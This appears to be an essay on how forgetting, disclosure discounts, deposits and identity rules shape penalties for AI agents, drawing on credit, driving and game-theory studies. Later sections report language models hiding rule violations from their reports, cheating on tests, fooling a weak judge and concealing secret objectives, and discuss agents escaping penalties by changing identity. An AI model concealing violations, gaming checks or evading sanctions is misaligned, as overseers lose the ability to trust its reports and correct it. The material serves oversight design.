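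Poorer borrowers with small loans, no home of their own and no defaults lost the most. They resembled the defaulters in every respect except their default history, which the law had hidden. Supporters had presented the law as help for people in difficulty after the 2010 earthquake, but much of the cost fell on people of similar means who had kept up their payments.

Deletion could still have been worthwhile if the winners valued their loans much more than the losers did. Liberman and colleagues think this unlikely and estimate a loss in overall welfare. They didn't have the interest rates on individual loans, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how banks set prices. It also leaves out the insurance that regular deletion gives everyone against the long-term consequences of a default.

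There is American evidence of the same drawback. In July 2017, credit bureaus removed all civil judgments and almost half of tax liens from credit reports, according to *Quarterly Consumer Credit Trends* (2019), published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Fulford and Nagypál (2020) found in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* that, a year later, people whose public records had been removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card. Their card limits had risen by 6%, and so had their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common. Lenders could rely less on a clean report there, because it was more likely to belong to someone whose judgment or lien had been deleted.

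Lenders in Sweden also became stricter when the shorter period was announced. Bos and Nakamura found that people with a given credit score could borrow less than before. But more people now had good scores, and total unsecured credit rose.

*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* finds that removing past bankruptcies from American credit reports would substantially help the people affected, at little cost to society as a whole. The cost may be small partly because few records are removed at a time. When a bureau clears a fifth of all adults at once, a clean record becomes much less informative, but removing a few old bankruptcies hardly changes the average risk among people with clean records.

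### The incentive to repay

The Chilean study can't show whether deletion encourages default. The law covered only past defaults, and bureaus kept recording new ones. Within three years, the default register listed nearly as many people as before, partly because many of those whose records had been cleared defaulted again. Chile had passed a similar law in 2002, so borrowers may have had some reason to expect another, but Liberman and colleagues didn't measure this. The Swedish jobs study can't show whether deletion encourages default either, because everyone in it had defaulted before the change was announced.

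Bos and Nakamura have the most direct evidence, from a fall of only six months in the average retention period. Borrowers with the shorter period defaulted more often, which Bos and Nakamura interpret as a response to the weaker penalty. But total defaults in the economy didn't rise, and overall default risk seems to have fallen. Both findings fit the theory that deletion weakens the incentive to avoid a first default but restores an incentive afterwards. A larger cut might have had a different result.

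Musto describes how incentives could work in both directions but doesn't measure them. Someone in financial trouble has more reason to file for bankruptcy if the flag will eventually disappear. Someone who has already filed has a reason to build a good record before then, because the flag's removal helps people with good scores the most.

### Drivers near the limit

Driving licences give a clearer view of incentives. In Quebec, each traffic conviction adds points to a driver's record, and the points expire after two years. Drivers lose their licence at 15 points (12 before 1990), which takes about six offences in two years at the average of 2.4 points each. The authority that keeps the record also imposes the suspension, so when one driver's points expire, drivers with clean records don't become harder to tell apart from that driver. The expiry affects them only if that driver then drives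 less carefully.

Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, predict that drivers will take more care after each new offence, because it brings them closer to a suspension. They also predict that drivers will gradually become less careful as their offences age, because points that are about to expire are less likely to combine with new ones.

These predictions are hard to test because bad drivers collect more points, so drivers with more points would commit more offences even if points had no effect on behaviour. The researchers therefore looked for a number of points at which the pattern reversed. In a sample of about 40,000 drivers, the rate of offences rose with points up to seven, where it was 2.65 times the rate for drivers with no points. It then dropped by about a fifth at nine points. Since drivers with nine points are probably worse drivers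 by nature, the true change in behaviour should be larger than this drop. The authority also sends drivers a warning letter at seven points.

The evidence on accidents was weaker because the accident rate kept rising until drivers had ten points. Drivers close to suspension may have focused more on spotting radar than on driving safely.

In *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, Chandler (2012) used records on almost 3 million drivers to test what happens when points expire. Chandler compared drivers who had the same number of points at a given date, some of whom were about to lose three. The table shows how many committed an offence in the two months after the points expired.

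| Points before the expiry | Three points expired | No points expired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| 14 | 10.7% | 5.9% |

Drivers with fewer than nine points showed no such effect. They were far from suspension, and many may not have known how many points they had.

A gap of similar size appeared in the two months before the points expired. Chandler interprets this as drivers relaxing early because they know their points will soon expire. The two groups may instead have differed from the start, in which case the expiry explains less of the gap than it seems to. The early gap is especially odd at 14 points, where any further offence should mean suspension, but Chandler found a loophole that could explain it. Points count from the date of conviction, so a driver can contest a ticket until some old points expire. Drivers who stood to lose their licence took three to four months longer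 than others to be convicted.

In December 1992, Quebec also began charging drivers with points more for insurance. Pinquet and colleagues estimate that this reduced offences by 15%, but the change applied to every driver, so they had no comparison group. The premium rose in steps. Just before renewal, another offence would add an expected $48 to the premium of a driver with two points, but only about $3 for a driver with four, who was unlikely to reach the next step. Drivers who understood the system would have taken much more care with two points than with four, but the researchers found no significant sign that they did.

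Evidence from other countries is more limited. Spain cancels all of a driver's points after two years without an offence, and France does the same but also lets individual offences expire. Chandler cites an estimate that Spain's system reduced road deaths by 14.5% after its introduction in 2006, but doubts the statistical method behind it.

### What carries over to software agents

The cost to those with clean records is the finding that carries over best to AI agents, because it depends on what clients can see and doesn't require agents to care about their records. Suppose 80 out of 100 payments agents have clean records and skip the check on 2% of jobs, while the other 20 have a violation on record and skip it on 12%. If each skipped check costs the client 100 on average, clients expect to lose 2 per job with a clean agent and 12 with a flagged one. After the registry deletes the violations,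 they expect to lose 4 per job with any agent. If fees adjust to match, each clean agent earns 2 less per job and each previously flagged agent earns 8 more. These gains and losses cancel out as long as clients hire everyone as often as before. In Chile they didn't cancel out, because so many borrowers with clean records borrowed less.

Deleting records hurts clean agents less if clients have other good evidence about them. In Chile, the deletion hardly affected predictions for people with large bank loans and bank defaults, since banks could still see both. A new agent with few completed jobs is more like the small borrowers who lost the most. A registry could protect new agents by publishing test results, but the extra information would also make it easier for clients to work out which agents have had violations deleted.

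The effects on cleared borrowers are harder to apply to AI agents. Many people default because of illness, divorce or the loss of a job, and their situation often improves with time, but an agent doesn't improve just because time passes. Musto's borrowers got into difficulty after lenders quickly gave them a lot of new credit, which suggests that, as a precaution, an operator could return an agent's permissions in stages after its record clears.

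Human responses to penalties are a poor guide to how an agent will respond. The language model agents in the experiments described earlier hardly reacted to sanctions, so unlike Quebec's drivers, they might not take more care near a limit. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could instead respond too closely to the penalties. Drivers overlooked the steps in their insurance premiums, but such an agent may learn exactly when another violation adds no penalty. It may also learn to delay investigations into its violations, as some drivers did. A designer can remove the benefit of delay by counting each violation from the date it happened.

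None of these studies compares a temporary record with a permanent one. Bos and Nakamura compare keeping records for three years with keeping them for an average of three and a half, and Musto follows people whose flags were set to expire after ten years. The Chilean law was a one-time amnesty for small debts. The closest evidence on permanence is the American Economic Association's observation, taken from Elul and Gottardi, that countries where bureaus always report defaults tend to have less credit. Those countries differ in many other ways, so the rule on deletion may not be why they have less credit.

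## Forgiveness earned by disclosure and repair

The designs so far clear a bad record after enough time or enough steps without a violation. But an agent doesn't improve by waiting, and a run of clean steps may only mean that the monitor missed a violation. A designer can instead forgive an agent for actions that address the violation, such as disclosing it or undoing the harm. Disclosure can reveal a flaw that the monitor would never have found and that every other copy of the model may share.

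### What hiding a violation is worth

Suppose the payments agent has skipped a check and can either report the skip or leave it out of its log. The designer finds half of all hidden skips and penalizes them the same as reported ones. With a permanent record, the agent loses 19 if it reports the skip and 9.5 on average if it hides it, so hiding it leaves the agent 9.5 better off. With a six-step penalty, hiding it leaves the agent only 2.5 better off. A longer penalty deters more violations, but it also gives the agent a stronger reason to hide the ones it commits anyway, including honest mistakes.

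Disclosure pays only if

$$L_{\text{disclosed}} \le p\,L_{\text{hidden}}$$

where $L$ is the discounted loss from each penalty and $p$ is the probability that the designer finds a hidden violation. If hidden skips lead to a permanent record and disclosed ones to a penalty of $n$ steps, both at 1 per step, this becomes $1-\gamma^n \le p$.

| Share of hidden skips found | Expected loss from hiding one | Longest penalty at which disclosure pays | Loss from that penalty |
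|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.1 | 44 steps | 17.0 |
| 75% | 14.3 | 27 steps | 14.2 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 13 steps | 9.2 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 6 steps | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4 steps | 3.5 |

The penalty for a disclosed skip must also outweigh the gain of 5, or the agent will skip the check and report it. Only the first four rows meet both conditions, but at the last row's detection rate, a permanent record without disclosure wouldn't deter the agent either.

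The table assumes that the designer finds hidden skips immediately. If finding them takes 20 steps, the agent discounts the later penalty so heavily that disclosure benefits it only up to eight steps, even if the designer eventually finds every skip. The penalty for a hidden violation should also start when the designer finds it, because a six-step penalty that started at the skip would already be over.

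### A discount for reporting yourself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a general model in which people can gain from an act that harms others. An authority examines each person with probability $p$ and fines the guilty $s$, so people commit the act if they gain at least $ps$. The authority then offers a smaller fine $r$ to anyone who reports the act, and doesn't examine those who do. If it sets $r = ps$, a discount of $s(1-p)$, all the guilty report. The same people commit the act as before, and the authority saves the cost of examining those who report.

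This answers much of the objection that amnesty invites violations. An agent that can choose between reporting and hiding weighs its gain against the smaller of the two expected losses. A discount of up to $s(1-p)$ doesn't lower that smaller loss, but a larger discount does, which weakens deterrence. The objection is therefore correct about a full amnesty. If disclosure cleared the payments agent's record at once, the agent could skip every check, report every skip and gain 100 in total.

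The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police know little, and a small one once the police have a strong case. Otherwise an agent could wait and confess only if an investigation started. They also note that people who know they are unlikely to get caught may not report. Similarly, an agent that can predict which steps the designer will audit has no reason to disclose that it skipped any of the others.

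If the discount for disclosure worked perfectly, every guilty agent would report, and anyone the authority later found guilty would be an innocent agent caught by a false positive, much as cartel members can fight a price war although nobody has cheated. In that case, a designer who gave a permanent record to every agent flagged for a violation it had not disclosed would be giving those records only to agents that had nothing to disclose. It would be safer to reserve the permanent record for agents that demonstrably concealed something, for example by altering a log.

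The savings depend on how the authority finds violations. Police must be at the roadside whether or not some drivers report themselves, and a monitor that checks every step does the same amount of checking however many agents confess. Disclosure is still useful in such cases because it can reveal violations that the monitor misses and give early warning. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill, where a prompt report can help limit the damage.

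They also observe that discounts in practice are often too small to make people report. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) finds that self-reports can help even when a scheme can't make everyone truthful, if the authority penalizes the lies it detects.

### Victims who keep quiet

When agents deal with one another, the victim may be the only witness. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that permanent exclusion can give victims a reason to keep quiet.

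In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol each have a partnership with the other two. Pairs meet at random times, and each partner chooses an effort $a$, which lowers that partner's payoff by $a^2$ and raises the other's by $a + a^2$. Nobody else sees what happened. People can conceal a past meeting but can't invent one.

Suppose three partners meet often enough, and are patient enough, for any two of them to sustain an effort of 10 without outside help. If software exposed anyone who cheated, and the other two then shunned the cheater forever, the threat of losing both partners would sustain an effort of 20.

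Without such software, Bob has to report Ann himself. Suppose everyone normally works at 13, Ann cheats Bob, and Bob then meets Carol, who knows nothing about it.

- If Bob tells Carol, they both shun Ann. Bob and Carol now have only each other to lose, so their effort falls to 10. Cooperation with Carol, now and in the future, is worth 110 to Bob.
- If Bob says nothing, Carol works at 13. Bob can make no effort and collect 13 + 13² = 182.

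Bob therefore keeps quiet and cheats Carol. He would tell the truth only if the normal effort were 10 or less, a level that two people can sustain without ostracism. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism never makes anyone better off than separate partnerships would.

If Ann's ostracism is temporary, Bob has a reason to stay honest, because cheating Carol would also put his future cooperation with Ann at risk. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can support more cooperation than permanent ostracism in groups of at least four, if people are patient enough or the group is large enough. In their construction, each cheater returns at a separate random time. The improvement disappears if everyone returns at once, because Bob could then cheat and still be back in time to work with Ann.

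The result doesn't hold if meetings are public. If partners sign and time-stamp a document before each deal and send it to a public repository, refusing to show what happened is suspicious. Permanent ostracism then works again, as long as partners can also prove how each behaved. If they could prove only that they met, the cheat and the victim would both claim that all went well. Victims' silence is therefore a minor problem on a platform that keeps full, reliable logs of its agents' dealings.

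Ali and Miller's result also depends on the victim losing a useful partner. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents instead had a reason to report, because each report could remove a rival. Ali and Miller's argument for readmission is strongest among agents that need one another, such as a buyer and its suppliers.

### Training a model to confess

A discount for disclosure works only if agents respond to it, and many language models leave violations out of their reports. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the software pushed the models to finish, they broke it in 43.6% of runs. In nearly all of the runs with violations, the rule had already appeared in a tool's output, yet the final reports often didn't disclose the violation.

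*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 model versions on tasks whose instructions conflicted with the tests. Versions that cheated more were less likely to report the conflict (correlation −0.74). By the paper's corrected estimates, about 83% of reports from honest runs mentioned the conflict, compared with 51% from runs with cheating. A report can mention the conflict without admitting to cheating, so the share of real confessions may be lower.

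In 2025, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes the method:

1. The model answers a request. In ordinary training, it earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. In the rest of the training, the researchers follow the answer with a request for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, how well it followed each one, and anything that was unclear.
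3. A reward model scores the confession only for completeness and accuracy.

Admitting a violation doesn't reduce the model's reward for its answer. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the violation.

This goes further than a full amnesty. The confession reward shouldn't encourage violations, since an accurate report of good conduct can score just as well, but it doesn't discourage them either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model learned to fool a weak judge with its answers while its confessions became more accurate. In one example, the researchers asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although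 the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had failed.

In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. The next table shows results from five evaluations for hallucination, or presenting invented information as fact. The figures are shares of all answers, with about 5% unaccounted for.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
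| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model admitted 93% of its hallucinations, but 22% of its confessions were false. Kaplow and Shavell assume that innocent people never report themselves. If each of the model's confessions carried even a light penalty, more than a fifth of the penalties would be for answers with nothing wrong in them. A designer should therefore investigate a confession before imposing any penalty.

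A model also can't confess to something it doesn't recognize as a violation, and The Decoder reports that unclear instructions caused most of the failed confessions. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well even without the special training, and that their tests provoked bad answers rather than dishonest confessions. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave if it had something to lose by confessing.

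*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested models under more pressure to lie. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it tasks with a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and made false admissions at most 1% of the time, but it pursued the secret objectives about as successfully as before. The test measured whether the model would reveal its instructions, which isn't quite the same as admitting what it had done.

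*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that both methods change the weights a model uses for its normal work, which could in theory make it worse at that work. The paper's method puts the honest behaviour in an add-on that stays off until the main task is done.

If a training program penalized a model for every confession, the model would have the same reason to hide violations as the payments agent. Training should therefore keep confessions separate from the penalty. In deployment, an operator can still use confessions to limit harm, for example by stopping a payment that the agent says it didn't check.

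### Credit for repairs

In an earlier example, the payments agent could run a skipped check late, losing 2, to avoid a further penalty. The designer can instead shorten the original penalty if the agent does the late check, but not by so much that skipping becomes profitable. In the table below, the designer catches every skip, each skip has its own penalty of 1 per step, and the agent does the late check one step after the skip. An agent that always checks on time earns 0.

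| Penalty without a late check | Penalty with a late check | Net result of skipping only | Net result of skipping and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | None | −0.03 | +3.1 |
| 6 steps | 4 steps | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| 7 steps | 4 steps | −0.73 | −0.42 |

In the first row, the agent profits whenever it skips a check and then repairs the omission. In the second, it has no reason to skip, but if it skips anyway, it does better to leave the damage unrepaired. The agent has a reason both to check on time and to repair a lapse only in the third row. In general, the reduced penalty plus the cost of the repair should exceed the gain from the violation but be less than the full penalty.

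Ali and Miller describe a similar condition for readmission. In one version of their three-person example, a cheat returns by "working for free" while the partner makes no effort, and the cheat loses exactly as much by doing this as they gain from being forgiven. Ali and Miller find it hard to extend this to larger groups, where not everyone knows who is guilty.

If an agent gains more than it loses by repairing harm, it can profit by causing harm in order to repair it. Suppose the designer gives agents a bonus of 4 for each omission they find and correct. The payments agent can then skip a check, "discover" the omission and collect the bonus. This raises its total gain from a skip to 6.9, so the penalty has to last nine steps instead of six. A trust score that credits repairs creates the same incentive. The designer could reward agents only for fixing errors they didn't cause, but two agents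 could then take turns, one causing errors for the other to fix.

Repair should earn a shorter penalty only if someone can verify that it undid the harm. A late check that recovers lost money qualifies, but an agent that has leaked customer data can't take it back. The agent should also have to disclose the violation first, because a quiet repair limits the damage but leaves the designer unaware of the cause.

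### Graduated sanctions

Some systems let an agent correct itself before it faces a serious penalty. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities with lasting shared resources, such as fisheries, tend to use *graduated sanctions*, punishing first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts these sanctions for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base.

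In Johnson's protocol, violations lead first to warnings, then to limits on how fast the agent can act, then to suspended privileges and finally to a ban. Many agents keep no memory between sessions and may not know about an earlier sanction, so the software enforces each restriction. Agents and their operators can also look up the agent's status.

The protocol treats broken agents differently from hostile ones. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest intent. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. It moves no closer to a ban, and it can return to full participation once repaired. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. This seems sensible, but a hostile agent could add random errors to pass as broken. An operator can also start a quarantine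 by reporting a fault, which gives them a reason to call deliberate violations malfunctions.

Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents over 500 rounds, 30 times in each of two scenarios. Johnson reports that no agent received even the lowest sanction, although a fifth of the agents in the harder scenario were malicious. Switching sanctions off changed none of the results. Johnson suggests that the reputation system may have already reduced the bad agents' influence, or that the thresholds were too lenient. But the paper contradicts itself by also reporting that 3.3% of honest and broken agents in one scenario and 6.8% in the other received at least a second-level sanction. The simulation therefore provides no evidence for or against graduated sanctions.

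Harré expects AI agents that plan ahead to avoid violations even if the first penalties are light, because later ones would be heavier. But this depends on how long a warning counts. Suppose the payments agent's first skip brings only a warning, which lapses after 50 clean steps. The agent can then skip one check in every 51 without a penalty, or 20 in 1,000 steps. If the warning never lapses, the agent gets only one free skip, but two false flags, however far apart, will bring an innocent agent a real penalty. Even if warnings lapse after 50 clean steps, a monitor with a 1% false flag rate has a 39% chance of flagging an innocent agent a second time before its first warning lapses.

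A designer who combines graduated sanctions with a discount for disclosure also has to decide how much a disclosed violation counts toward a ban. If it counts in full, an agent one violation away from a ban has the strongest reason to hide the next one.

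## Agents that can change identity

A penalty can't outlast the identity it is attached to. Escaping a bad record by taking a new identity is called *whitewashing*, and software can do it far more easily than people. In October 2026, Binance was giving away names for agents' wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Adds .ai Names to Agentic Wallets for AI Agents*.

Suppose the payments agent loses 3 by replacing its identity. With a permanent record, it would lose 19 by keeping its identity, so it replaces it and loses only 3. Since it gains 5 by skipping a check, no record deters it, however long or severe the penalty.

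### When a permanent record drives the agent away

Suppose a new identity costs the agent 8, counting fees and the work it loses as an unknown newcomer. Like the other losses, this is valued at the time of the skip.

| Record | Loss if the agent stays | Loss if it leaves | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 19 | 8 | Takes a new identity |
| Fades, keeping 90% of its weight per step | 6.55 | 8 | Stays |

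Either kind of record deters a single violation. But if an agent commits one anyway, a permanent record leads it to change identity, and clients who meet it again don't know about the violation. With a fading record, the agent keeps its identity, so the record stays attached to it for as long as it matters. An honest agent with a false flag would respond to each record in the same way, so a permanent record would lead it to change identity too.

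Fading makes this difference only if a new identity costs between 6.55 and 19. If it costs less, the agent leaves under both records, and if it costs more, the agent stays under both.

The option to leave also undermines fading penalties that add up, which deterred every run of violations in the earlier calculations. A worsening record doesn't deter an agent about to abandon its identity. If it skips two checks in a row and then leaves, it gains 9.75 and loses 8.55, of which 0.95 is for one step with a bad record and 7.60 is for the new identity. The loss from taking a new identity would have to be about 23 to make every such run unprofitable, including the hardest to deter, which is ten skips long.

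### Why newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that distrust of newcomers can discourage identity changes, just as a fee for new identities can. The paper is about early online forums and auction sites. One of its cases is a woman who invented illnesses in a support group, was found out, and moved on to the next group.

In the paper's model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every identity, but players can take a new identity for free.

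If players had to keep their identities, they could sustain full cooperation by punishing each defector for one period. With free identities, a defector comes back as a newcomer and escapes the punishment. Friedman and Resnick's solution is that newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. If players stay for ten periods on average, veterans have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff per period is then

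$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

which is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If players stay for only five periods, it falls to 0.89, so a market of short-lived agents would lose more.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which players distrust all newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only when someone defected in the previous period, for example, would help little, because someone defects by mistake in almost every period. Honest newcomers therefore face distrust because they might be earlier players with new identities.

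Clients could make a new identity cost the payments agent 23 by paying newcomers 2 less per step for their first 19 steps. Every honest new agent would lose the same amount.

An entry fee would let clients trust newcomers, but it is hard to set when some players are much richer than others. Suppose that taking part is worth 10 to each player, that a defection gains 1, and that rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee has to be at least 100 to deter the rich from defecting and re-entering, but poor players won't pay more than 10. A fee for AI agents could similarly exclude small developers without deterring large companies.

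Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once for a given market or forum. An intermediary checks who is asking but never learns which identifier they receive. Friedman and Resnick compare this to the intermediary signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which transfers the signature to the identifier inside. Players distrust anyone without such an identifier, so everyone has a reason to get one. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue identifiers to the people or companies that run the agents, since anyone can copy the software.

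### When a good reputation is worth stealing with

In Friedman and Resnick's model, all veterans have the same opportunities. In reality, an agent with a better reputation has more to lose, but clients also trust it with more money, which it could steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model both effects.

1. An agent's reputation has a level $F$, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity $M$, which is how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1.
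2. Together they determine $v$, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, $v = \sqrt{FM}$, so an excellent score with no history attracts no business.
3. If the agent works honestly, it earns a share $f$ of this business as fees and chooses how much effort to make. Its reputation then moves toward the rating $s$ that its work earns:

$$F_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)F_t + \lambda s$$

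4. If it cheats, it takes a larger share $\theta$ of the business at once, pays a cost $\kappa_R$ to re-establish itself, and continues from a worse position. It may keep its identity with a lower rating, or start again under a new one with almost no reputation.
5. The agent compares the two choices, including everything it expects to earn afterwards, and takes the better one.

The comparison is simplest when reputations change very slowly. An agent that cheats gains $\theta$ once for each unit of business, while an honest one earns $f$ at every step, which is worth $f/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if $\theta$ is larger than $f/(1-\gamma)$, and less tempting if it is smaller.

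The next table applies their formulas with the main numerical settings: a cheat takes 70% of the business, fees are 6%, re-establishment costs 0.05, and a new identity attracts business of 0.01.

| Discount factor | Current business | Value of honest work | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

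With a discount factor of 0.90, the agent stays honest until its business exceeds about 0.45, and then it cheats. Its clean record up to that point is no evidence that it will stay honest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent is honest at every size.

These figures probably overstate how much an agent loses by cheating, because a reputation that changes very slowly stays near the bottom after a restart. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer and found that the formulas were almost exact when each update moved the reputation by 0.1% of the gap, but became less accurate as this rate rose to 20%.

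### How much reputation should survive

Suppose an agent with a perfect, mature reputation cheats and keeps its identity. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the cheating earns a rating of zero, the agent's level falls from 1 to 0.9, its maturity doesn't change, and it keeps 95% of its business. It could cheat 87 times in a row and still attract more business than a newcomer.

Gatta and colleagues prove that cheating becomes more attractive as agents keep more of their reputation after doing it, if the value of each future position is held fixed. In their full numerical solutions, where those values can change, cheating was generally the best choice over a wider range of reputations for agents that kept their identities than for agents that had to start again.

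A forced restart is a punishment here because even the damaged reputation is worth more than a blank one. Whitewashing becomes attractive when a blank reputation is worth more. The harshest penalty a record can impose is therefore roughly a newcomer's treatment plus the cost of a new identity. A designer who wants to deter serious violations can lower an agent's standing to that level, but going lower only makes the agent abandon its identity. An average that gives each new signal a weight of 0.1, the default in Microsoft's draft, stays far above that level after one violation unless the designer adds a separate rule for serious violations.

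### Deposits

An agent can't escape a penalty by changing identity if it has deposited the money in advance. In a *staking* scheme, the agent locks up a deposit and forfeits it after a proven violation. In the model, the deposit is a share $\kappa_S$ of the agent's current business, so an agent that cheats gains only $\theta - \kappa_S$.

With the settings above, a discount factor of 0.90 and a cost of 3% per step for locked money, a deposit of about 8% of the business is enough to deter cheating at every level of reputation. Deterring an agent that ignored the future entirely would take a deposit of about 61%. Deposits can therefore deter short-sighted agents that a record can't, provided those agents respond to money.

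Honest agents also pay for deposits. In this example, the smaller deposit costs an honest agent 4% of its fees and the larger one 30%. If locked money costs more than $1-\gamma$ per step, raising the deposit can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because an honest agent pays that cost at every step. In the slow-reputation case, this never makes an honest agent cheat as long as fees exceed the cost of the deposit. Gatta and colleagues leave larger deposits for future work.

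They also prove that a larger deposit never increases honest agents' effort and can reduce it, because the deposit makes the business that a better reputation brings less profitable. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it to lower its cost.

Deposits also need a reliable judge. If the payments agent's monitor catches half of all skipped checks and flags 1% of proper ones, the agent has to forfeit about 10.2 per flag for the deposit to deter it. An honest agent then loses about 0.10 per step to false flags. The deposit must also stay locked until the monitor has had time to find a violation. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer describes such a system for computing jobs. A worker locks up a deposit and delivers a result, which anyone can then challenge for a limited time. The loser of the dispute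 forfeits the deposit.

### Permanent records on disposable identities

The ERC-8004 registries combine a record that is almost impossible to erase with an identity that is easy to discard. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an early text of the standard, nobody can delete the references stored on the blockchain. In the deployed version, a client can revoke feedback, but it stays on record, marked as revoked. Anyone can register an agent, though, and its identity is a token that the owner can sell or give away. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity without an economic one, because the token doesn't show who is ultimately responsible.

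By May 13, 2026, the registries held 173,473 agents on three blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that few of them looked like working services.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
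| Typical cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. This suggests common control but doesn't prove it.

Registrations have grown quickly since then. In October 2026 the tracking site ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of which had a readable description. When the site contacted 2,579 agent hosts, 683 answered.

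Faking a good reputation costs almost nothing. The registry blocks owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a second wallet. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. For the typical agent rated on a 100-point scale, one more top rating would raise the average above 90.

A bad reputation is just as easy to fake. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-reviewed agent, which has 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to zero. An honest agent could then have good reason to change its identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and a limit on the influence of each person or organization instead of each wallet.

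Clients can also limit how much they entrust to an agent based on its rating. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the registry sets no such limits, and proposes basing them on the trust that honest agents have already extended. Creating more fake identities then doesn't raise the total that honest agents have at risk.

### What the record should attach to

A designer can attach a record to one running copy of an agent, to a version of the agent, to the underlying model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or to whoever operates or owns the agent.

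| Record attached to | What ends it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | The copy shuts down | A restart erases the record |
| A version, meaning the model with its prompt and tools | Any change to these | A trivial change erases the record |
| The model's weights | Retraining | One operator's bad prompt counts against everyone who uses the model |
| The operator or owner | A new company or a false name | The record is weak evidence about a new agent |

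Whether a record should be tied to a version, an owner or a single copy of an agent depends on the record's purpose. To predict behaviour, clients need to know the version, because the same model can behave differently with other instructions or tools. To deter violations, the record has to affect someone who remains after the agent is gone, usually the owner. To limit harm right away, the operator may need to block only one copy, for example if a malicious document has misled it.

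ERC-8004 doesn't make these distinctions. In the *ERC-8004* forum thread, another developer objects that an agent's signature doesn't include its language model, although the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the model. An owner can therefore replace the model and keep the agent's good record. The owner can also sell the identity along with its feedback. Friedman and Resnick cite research by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end. But clients then need to know that the name has a new owner. A registry could show the date of each transfer, although some transfers are harmless. For example, one platform on Base registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

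Several projects aim to identify the people behind agents. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, has joined one such project. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes competing proposals based on internet domain names, and notes that the companies behind them have a commercial interest. A domain name alone wouldn't stop whitewashing, since an owner can buy another.

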